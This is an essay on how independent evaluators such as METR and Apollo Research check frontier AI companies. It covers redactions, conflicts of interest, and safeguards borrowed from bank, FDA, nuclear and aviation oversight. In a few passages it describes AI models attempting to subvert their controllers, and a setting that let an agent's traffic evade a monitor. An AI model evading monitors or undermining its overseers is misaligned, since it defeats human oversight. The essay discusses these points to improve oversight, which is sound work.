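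METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can follow one part of the argument in the public report. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into its own version of an index created by Epoch AI. METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but reasonable changes to the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models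 are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

So the index supports some acceleration but leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how much. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The removed material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Bottlenecks determine whether the acceleration will continue. METR could publish its finding that it saw none likely to stop it, but readers can't examine the reasons.

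METR did what it could within these limits. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described the removals that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the information. The redactions are more serious because, as METR warned, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with Anthropic's internal data might disagree with METR, as the two teams that analysed the Infuse trials disagreed with each other, but outsiders cannot tell as long as only METR has seen the data.

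Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the information could help rivals, is plausible, because competitors would want a good account of how a company speeds up its research. It could also count as a safety argument, if faster competitors would make the race more dangerous. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and he praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He also wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

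### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access revealed something that the public could not have found alone. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had greatly accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the unpublished version that METR read, the company's best guess was slightly under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

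A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so Anthropic's public wording was not false on that indicator. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's publications, but it left this comparison in.

The exact wording mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed that threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and interpreted METR's report and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already reached what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

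Some of METR's staff seem to have changed their minds because of what they saw. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of METR had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This is mild evidence that the evaluators followed the data rather than their expectations. It is weaker evidence of independence from Anthropic, because METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration supported the public position of the company's chief executive, Amodei, who had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. METR's criticism of the company's wording is better evidence of independence, because Anthropic had little to gain from it.

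Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) also argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people expect too much of auditors at this stage, because companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could simply verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and good scores may show only that the model learned in training to do well on the tests. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, a trusted group's private verdict is a poor substitute for publishing the evidence. NIST made a similar argument when it declined to review forensic laboratories' data in private.

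The argument is strong for evidence about methods but weaker for trade secrets. A company could publish how it tests for deception without helping competitors much, whereas data on its training runs might help them a lot. Giving several evaluators access to such data would at least show whether they agree.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

The harshest criticism of METR's role came in September, before Anthropic announced the terms of access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to do what Amodei suggested.

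METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, as would an auditor whose managers had such a history with the client's managers.

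Gyges also traces financial links between Anthropic and METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR seems to have mostly ended that connection, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

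METR refuses cash from AI companies but uses their tokens for free. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge for them. Gyges estimates that METR's free tokens are worth millions of dollars.

METR's rules address some of this. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It can't take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from the European Union's AI Office. An evaluator with this many funders could probably survive losing any one of them.

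The rules have gaps. The ban on donations covers companies' employees, but it doesn't obviously cover outside investors, or a foundation whose money comes from them. METR uses the free tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company cut them off, METR would lose a resource for that work as well as the means to assess the company. The tokens are less worrying than a salary because nobody at METR gets richer by using them, but they give the companies some power over its work.

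The social ties are harder to remove than the financial ones, and Kwak would expect them to sway METR's judgment even without any payment. METR could hire people from elsewhere, but few outsiders would have the skills. Gyges suggests that an accounting firm should publicly review METR for conflicts of interest. The review would show how common such ties are, though not how much they affect METR's judgment.

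METR's published criticisms partly answer the charge that it is too close to the companies it evaluates. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and pointed out that the company's wording hid a factor of 1.97. But METR's report on the four companies also shows that it held back some unflattering claims to protect its relationships, and the public can't tell how many.

Gyges's point about size is right for the kind of supervision Amodei described. METR had about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't check every training run or learn of every incident, as a team of bank supervisors might hope to. But they can answer a specific question, as METR did in the autumn with less than three people's time.

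The lack of legal authority may be the hardest objection to answer, though Gyges calls it the least of them. Unlike a bank, which can't send its regulator away, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know that. Publicity gives METR some protection, because Anthropic would have to explain why it had removed an evaluator it had praised. That protection is probably strongest while the public is paying attention and the findings are tolerable. In both May and November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither review shows what the company would do if its evaluators concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

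## Safeguards for evaluators who work close to the operator

Bank supervisors, nuclear regulators and aviation authorities have relied for decades on people who judge a company from inside it. Their rules for keeping those people candid are natural models for METR's work at Anthropic, but the evidence that the rules work is uneven. The simplest safeguard comes from medical devices, where manufacturers can work closely with some users during development because different users take part in the final test.

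### Fresh users and unseen tests

The FDA sets out this arrangement in its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. During development, manufacturers watch people use early versions and change the design. They then run a validation test, in which representative users carry out every critical task with the final design in realistic conditions. The FDA tells manufacturers not to use their own employees as participants, except in rare cases where all the users are employees, such as specialised service staff. The international standard IEC 62366-1 also requires manufacturers to plan both formative and summative evaluations.

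Testing an alarm with a nurse who helped design it creates a similar problem to testing it with the manufacturer's employees. She finds the right button at once because she asked for it to go there, while a new colleague may never find it. So even if the nurse is impartial, the alarm's final test needs users who did not help design it.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Laura Faulkner's 2003 paper *Beyond the Five-User Assumption* gives some support for a number that size. She had 60 people test the same program, then drew random groups from them and counted the share of known problems each group had found. Some groups of five found only 55% of the problems, but every group of 20 found at least 95%.

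Finding design faults is easier than showing that mistakes are rare. Even if 18% of all nurses would make a dangerous mistake with the alarm, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 15 nurses tested would. The manufacturer also usually runs the validation itself, so this safeguard brings in new users but not a new evaluator.

For AI models, the nearest equivalent to a fresh user is a test that the company has never seen. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks. As with the withheld FrontierMath solutions, a large gap suggests that material has leaked. SecureBio also gives companies only summary results, so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. Even with these measures, a model may recognise an unseen task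 as a test.

Embedding evaluators in a company makes it harder to keep co-design and evaluation separate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, recommends that evaluators stay in a company continuously and check whether its repairs work. METR's work at Anthropic shows why this is useful. A METR employee found that changing a single setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic so that the monitoring system ignored it. METR called the flaw highly non-obvious to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. But an evaluator who finds such a flaw and suggests how to fix it has become a co-designer of the monitor, so somebody else should test the repair.

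Charnock and colleagues propose that staff of the evaluation organisation who do not work inside the company periodically review the findings. This requires few extra people, but it works only if the reviewers can see the evidence, and a company that keeps its records on its own premises may not let them.

### Moving inspectors on

Rotation deals with a different problem, the familiarity that grows when one person inspects the same place for years. George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared FDA inspections of medical device plants with later product recalls. They found a higher risk of recalls when the inspector had inspected the plant before. They suspected that returning inspectors become complacent, and recommended rotating them.

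This evidence is useful because the inspector does not control recalls. But the FDA did not assign inspectors at random. It may have sent the same person back to a troubled plant, which would have had more recalls whoever inspected it.

Accounting research suggests the opposite. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that long relationships made fraud more likely. New auditors may miss fraud because they don't yet know the business. Companies with something to hide may also be more likely to change auditors, so this study has much the same weakness as the first.

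Rotation can also fail because the new evaluator faces the same incentives. The old system in Gujarat limited how long an audit firm could stay with a plant, but false reports were still common. The next auditor also depended on the plant for payment.

Alternating between organisations may work better. Federal and state examiners take turns at many American banks, on a schedule the banks don't choose. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) used this schedule to compare the two on the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. This doesn't show that every federal downgrade was right, but a bank examined only by the state would have looked safer. For AI, this suggests having METR and another organisation take turns at the same company, in addition to moving individual METR employees.

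The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and has long limited their stay at one site to seven years, which gives them time to learn how the plant works. But rotating resident inspectors, however often, does not address any pressure on their superiors. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission had earlier let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, and its inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to save the owner money.

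A seven-year term is too long for AI evaluators, because a company's systems can change within weeks. But very short terms would lose much of the benefit of embedding, since an evaluator may need months to understand how a company trains and monitors its models. Staggering terms so that one team member leaves at a time would help, because a newcomer could question old assumptions while colleagues still know where the records are.

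### Job offers, shares and large clients

An evaluator who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient even if nobody makes an offer. American law addresses this in banking with a cooling-off period. For a year after leaving their posts, certain senior bank examiners may not take paid work from an institution they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI, and Brundage and colleagues want it to apply in both directions, so that people who leave an AI company would also have to wait before auditing.

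A cooling-off period can bar evaluators from joining the company they evaluate, which removes a reason to please it, or from joining its rivals, which protects its secrets. A specialist subject to both bans would have few employers left. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from taking a job with a competitor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all based there. A binding rule would therefore probably need legislation.

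There is little evidence that cooling-off periods make examiners tougher. Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking, and found no support for that explanation. But the temptation may be greater in AI, where a nonprofit employee could gain a lot in salary and shares by joining a company.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the danger with a deliberately absurd story. A man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluation organisation, and takes money from the charity of their father, an investor in the company. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. He also points out that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership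 by a competitor of the company they assess, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.

Evaluators partly wrote the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio helped to develop it and now follows it, which makes SecureBio both a builder and an operator of the tool. That probably makes the standard more practical, but it is also a reason to let someone else decide whether it is strict enough. The Forum's open letter cites METR's report on four AI companies as an early use of AEF-1. That project still allowed a company to leave without readers being told, and some of METR's supporting details were left out without a note. A statement that an evaluation follows AEF-1 therefore does not guarantee that readers will learn of every gap.

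Evaluation organisations can easily manage some conflicts of interest by keeping the affected staff away from one company. Apollo Research removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under review. A former Google employee can then still evaluate OpenAI, although loyalty to Google may make them too harsh on a competitor.

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, but disclosure leaves readers to decide how much money is too much. A ban on owning shares in the company is the simplest limit, though former employees may hold shares that are hard to sell. Limits on revenue are harder to set. Under the international ethics code for accountants, an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years running has to consider an outside review of its audit, and after five such years it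 must normally give up the client.

An AI evaluator funded only by fees from AI companies could hardly meet that limit, because it would need at least seven clients of equal size and there are not many more frontier companies than that. The limit is realistic only for an organisation that gets most of its money elsewhere, as METR does from donors. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no funding for other assessments, and states in each public report which arrangement applied.

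The AI Evaluator Forum also says that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company. This is a demanding condition for Apollo. If an AI company became a large customer for its monitoring software, Apollo would have to choose between selling the software and evaluating the company, or ask another organisation to do the assessment.

### Examiners at the New York Fed

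In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors had done so little about the risks that led to the financial crisis. The New York Fed stationed examiners inside the largest banks. Beim's confidential report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks, avoided speaking up and weakened findings to reach consensus. One employee told him that capture was visible within three weeks of starting the job.

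These examiners worked for a public body, and the banks could not hire or dismiss them. The one-year rule on jobs was already in force before the crisis. So public employment and a cooling-off period did not prevent the deference that Beim described. But his report relied on interviews, and people looking back on a disaster may exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming.

Beim advised the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, seemed to be such a person. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. According to Segarra, her superiors pressed her to change that finding and dismissed her in 2012 because she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released extracts in 2014.

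The New York Fed rejected Segarra's account, saying it had dismissed her for poor performance and that her findings played no part. Goldman said it did have a conflicts policy. A court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman. The recordings show hesitant and deferential supervisors, but a few hours of broadcast extracts can't establish why she lost her job.

Even if its account is accurate, the New York Fed had no convincing way to show that it had considered her disagreement on its merits. Her objection went to the same managers who ran the relationship with Goldman. Shortly after the broadcast, the Federal Reserve Board in Washington ordered a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached the people who made decisions. An evaluation organisation also needs a way for its own staff's dissenting views to reach decision-makers. If an embedded METR employee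 thinks that METR's managers are softening a report to keep access, a complaint to Anthropic's board can help only if METR lets the employee make it.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, goes further than embedding its own staff by letting employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf. It does this because the makers have far more engineers than it does. Until the 2000s, the FAA usually appointed these representatives and dealt with them directly. Under a later system, Boeing selected the representatives and its managers supervised them.

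Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a new flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. In its final report, published in September 2020, a US House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the program activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

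The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the representatives who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey shows that many of these people did not feel free to do the regulator's job while Boeing employed them. It does not prove that pressure caused the crashes. The FAA also made mistakes, and its managers sometimes overruled its engineers.

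In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual representatives, protected their communication with the agency and introduced penalties for interfering with them. These changes keep the engineers' knowledge available but give Boeing less control over who uses it. It is too early to say how well they work, because serious accidents are rare and Boeing has changed much else since 2019.

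The arrangement resembles an AI company's internal safety team more than it resembles METR. Such a team knows the models best and will always do most of the testing. A regulator could approve the team's leaders and give them a protected way to report concerns, which would help at companies with no embedded evaluator.

### Four decisions that shape an evaluation

The main proposals for AI borrow from these fields but differ in how much control they leave the company. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that licensed bodies check AI systems, and they worry that working inside companies encourages capture. The table compares their proposal with three others.

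| Proposal | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who may redact | Who hears serious concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | The company, which should choose several independent organisations | Open, but pay can't depend on findings, and funding must survive a dispute | The company, for a limited time and on listed grounds | The company's board and other oversight bodies, directly |
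| Charnock and colleagues | The company and the evaluator agree | Open, but without significant commercial ties | The company, narrowly; the evaluator states whether the gaps matter | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body |
| Brundage and colleagues | The company, under standard terms that stop it shopping for a lenient auditor | Often the company, though they want other models soon | Auditor and company may publish a redacted version | The board and executives get the full report, as do regulators in some cases |
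| Kalkar and colleagues | An oversight body decides which organisations qualify | A fund that separates payer from evaluator | Needs further research | Regulators decide which risks call for intervention |

The proposals come closest to agreement on redaction. The Forum would let companies remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Charnock and colleagues add that a company must not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and that evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every quarter. These are good rules, but "intellectual property" could cover almost anything about how a company trains a model. METR's report on research at Anthropic lost much of its evidence to redactions made on roughly that ground. None of these rules would clearly have forbidden those redactions, so it would be useful to add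 a neutral person who can read the material and settle disputes.

They differ more on selection. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, thinks companies should decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and should do so where an assessment is most likely to produce meaningful results. Charnock and colleagues object that a company may invite a review when it expects a good result and put one off when it doesn't. They would prefer continuous access. Where that is not yet possible, they suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after events such as a serious incident or a large increase in a model's abilities. The company would still have to tell the evaluator about such events.

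Random inspections solve part of this problem, because the company can't tidy up before a visit it doesn't expect. Food and drug inspectors already make unannounced visits. An AI company would need to arrange passes, laptops and supervision in advance, but it could do this once for a team that may then arrive on any day of the quarter.

A company may also influence an evaluation by rejecting particular people. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a country's consent to send a particular inspector there. AI companies have good reasons to vet people who will see their secrets, but if they can refuse someone without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether they rejected a security risk or a tough evaluator. Companies should at least have to explain a refusal to the evaluator's organisation, which could then publish the number of refusals.

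Kalkar and colleagues go furthest on payment, but others have made similar suggestions. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum. Since the Forum belongs to the companies, somebody else would need to choose who gets the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

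Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome. Two of the four work at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company, and the paper argues for evaluating many everyday uses of AI as well as the most powerful models. That would create a lot of work for evaluators. They may still be right that a model's safety depends on where people use it, as was the case when hospitals used sepsis alarms with different groups of patients.

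The proposals mostly rely on the company's board to handle serious concerns. The public report on METR's first pilot at Anthropic described no formal procedure, yet Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR pointed it out. This showed goodwill, but the repair was easy. If a finding would delay a profitable model, the board may agree with the executives that the delay is unnecessary. Charnock and colleagues would then let the evaluator go to a government body, but they acknowledge that companies may refuse to take part voluntarily if evaluators can do this.

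Brundage and colleagues would add a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. It could withdraw accreditation from auditors that do poor work. Kalkar and colleagues also want their oversight body to keep checking that the organisations it has approved still qualify. Either body could give evaluators a reason not to be too lenient, much as a third party does in Ayres and Braithwaite's theory.

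### Testing a stated claim

Evaluators with access also need to know what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or disprove a company's specific safety claims. OpenAI similarly thinks that the most useful reports state which claim a test was meant to check. This approach is compatible with any answer to the four questions in the table, because it concerns the content of the evaluation.

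Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives an example. It lists four claims that a company should be able to make about whether its models try to undermine the people controlling them:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
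- The company would detect reasoning that led to it.

Writing the claims down first makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. It also limits the effect of sympathy, because an evaluator who likes the safety team still has to say whether each claim is true. A company could weaken the method by choosing only claims it knows it can meet, so it matters that Apollo, not OpenAI, proposed this list.

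Some of the claims are easier to test than others. No sample of records can prove the third claim, though a single counterexample would disprove it. Suppose a model attempts subversion once in 100,000 runs. Evaluators who read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have less than a 10% chance of seeing an attempt, and they would need to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance. They would probably use another AI model to read that many, and would then have to show that this model can recognise subversion. If they found no attempt, honest evaluators would report that, along with how rare attempts would have to be for them to miss every one.

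### What the law requires

Voluntary agreements let a company end the evaluation, so many of the safeguards depend on law. The most developed is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing it is optional, but is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the company searched early but failed to find a qualified evaluator.

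The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but its effect depends on who counts as qualified. A company that sets very strict requirements, or offers poor terms, may find no one. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on who counts as qualified. A public list of approved evaluators would make it easier to check whether a company had really searched.

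Illinois has gone further by making an outside audit compulsory. From 2028, its law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with duties such as publishing a framework for catastrophic risks and describing how they use outside assessors. Because the developer still hires the auditor, this part of the law resembles the old system in Gujarat. An auditor may also find that a developer has followed its framework even though the framework is weak.

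California took the opposite approach in a law passed in September 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813 lets organisations apply to the state for recognition as independent verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require any AI company to use one. Illinois requires audits, but no public body chooses the auditors. A company that must have an audit in Illinois could hire an organisation that California has recognised, which would combine some of the benefits of both laws.

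The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have had organisations licensed through the Commerce Department assess large developers every six months. The SAFE AI Act would instead put the government's own evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the latter bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

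Government evaluators would have two advantages over METR. A company could not end their access, and they could take a serious finding directly to an authority that could act on it. But the New York Fed's examiners also had both advantages. A law that creates such posts should therefore also specify how an examiner can record a disagreement, who outside the local team will read it, and how long anyone may stay at one company.

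### Too few people to follow every rule

Strict independence would exclude many of the people who know how to evaluate frontier models. The proposals show how small the field is. Four of the eight people who wrote GovAI's paper also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose other authors included six people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Charnock and colleagues conclude that a blanket ban on prior connections to AI companies would be impractical and undesirable, and prefer that conflicts be disclosed and managed.

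Together, the safeguards increase the number of evaluators the field needs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five companies each host a team of six, for 30 posts in total. If evaluators spend two years in a post and then a year away from all the companies, the field needs 45 people to fill the posts. If one qualified person in three has a tie that disqualifies them everywhere, it needs about 68 qualified people to choose from. Having two separate organisations at each company doubles that to about 135. By comparison, METR, one of the largest evaluation groups, has about 35 employees, and not all of them evaluate models.

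The easiest way to disqualify fewer evaluators is to ban them only from the company where they have a conflict. Most of the disqualified third could then work at other companies. Companies might object that evaluators who move between rivals will carry secrets, so this safeguard needs strict rules on notes and devices.

Evaluation organisations can also divide the work, since only some of it requires experience of training frontier models. A security specialist can test whether a monitor covers all of a company's agents, and an accountant or investigator can check whether staff followed up the monitor's alerts. People with ties to the company could explain how its systems work and suggest where to look, as Boeing's engineers did for the FAA. Colleagues without such ties could then run the decisive tests and sign the conclusion.

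That division has a limit, because judging whether a training method will still work on the next, more capable model may take the skills of a senior alignment researcher. Nearly all such researchers have worked at an AI company or have close friends at one. For these questions, two evaluators with different, disclosed ties, one perhaps from a rival company, may be more trustworthy than a single evaluator who has no ties but can't follow the argument.
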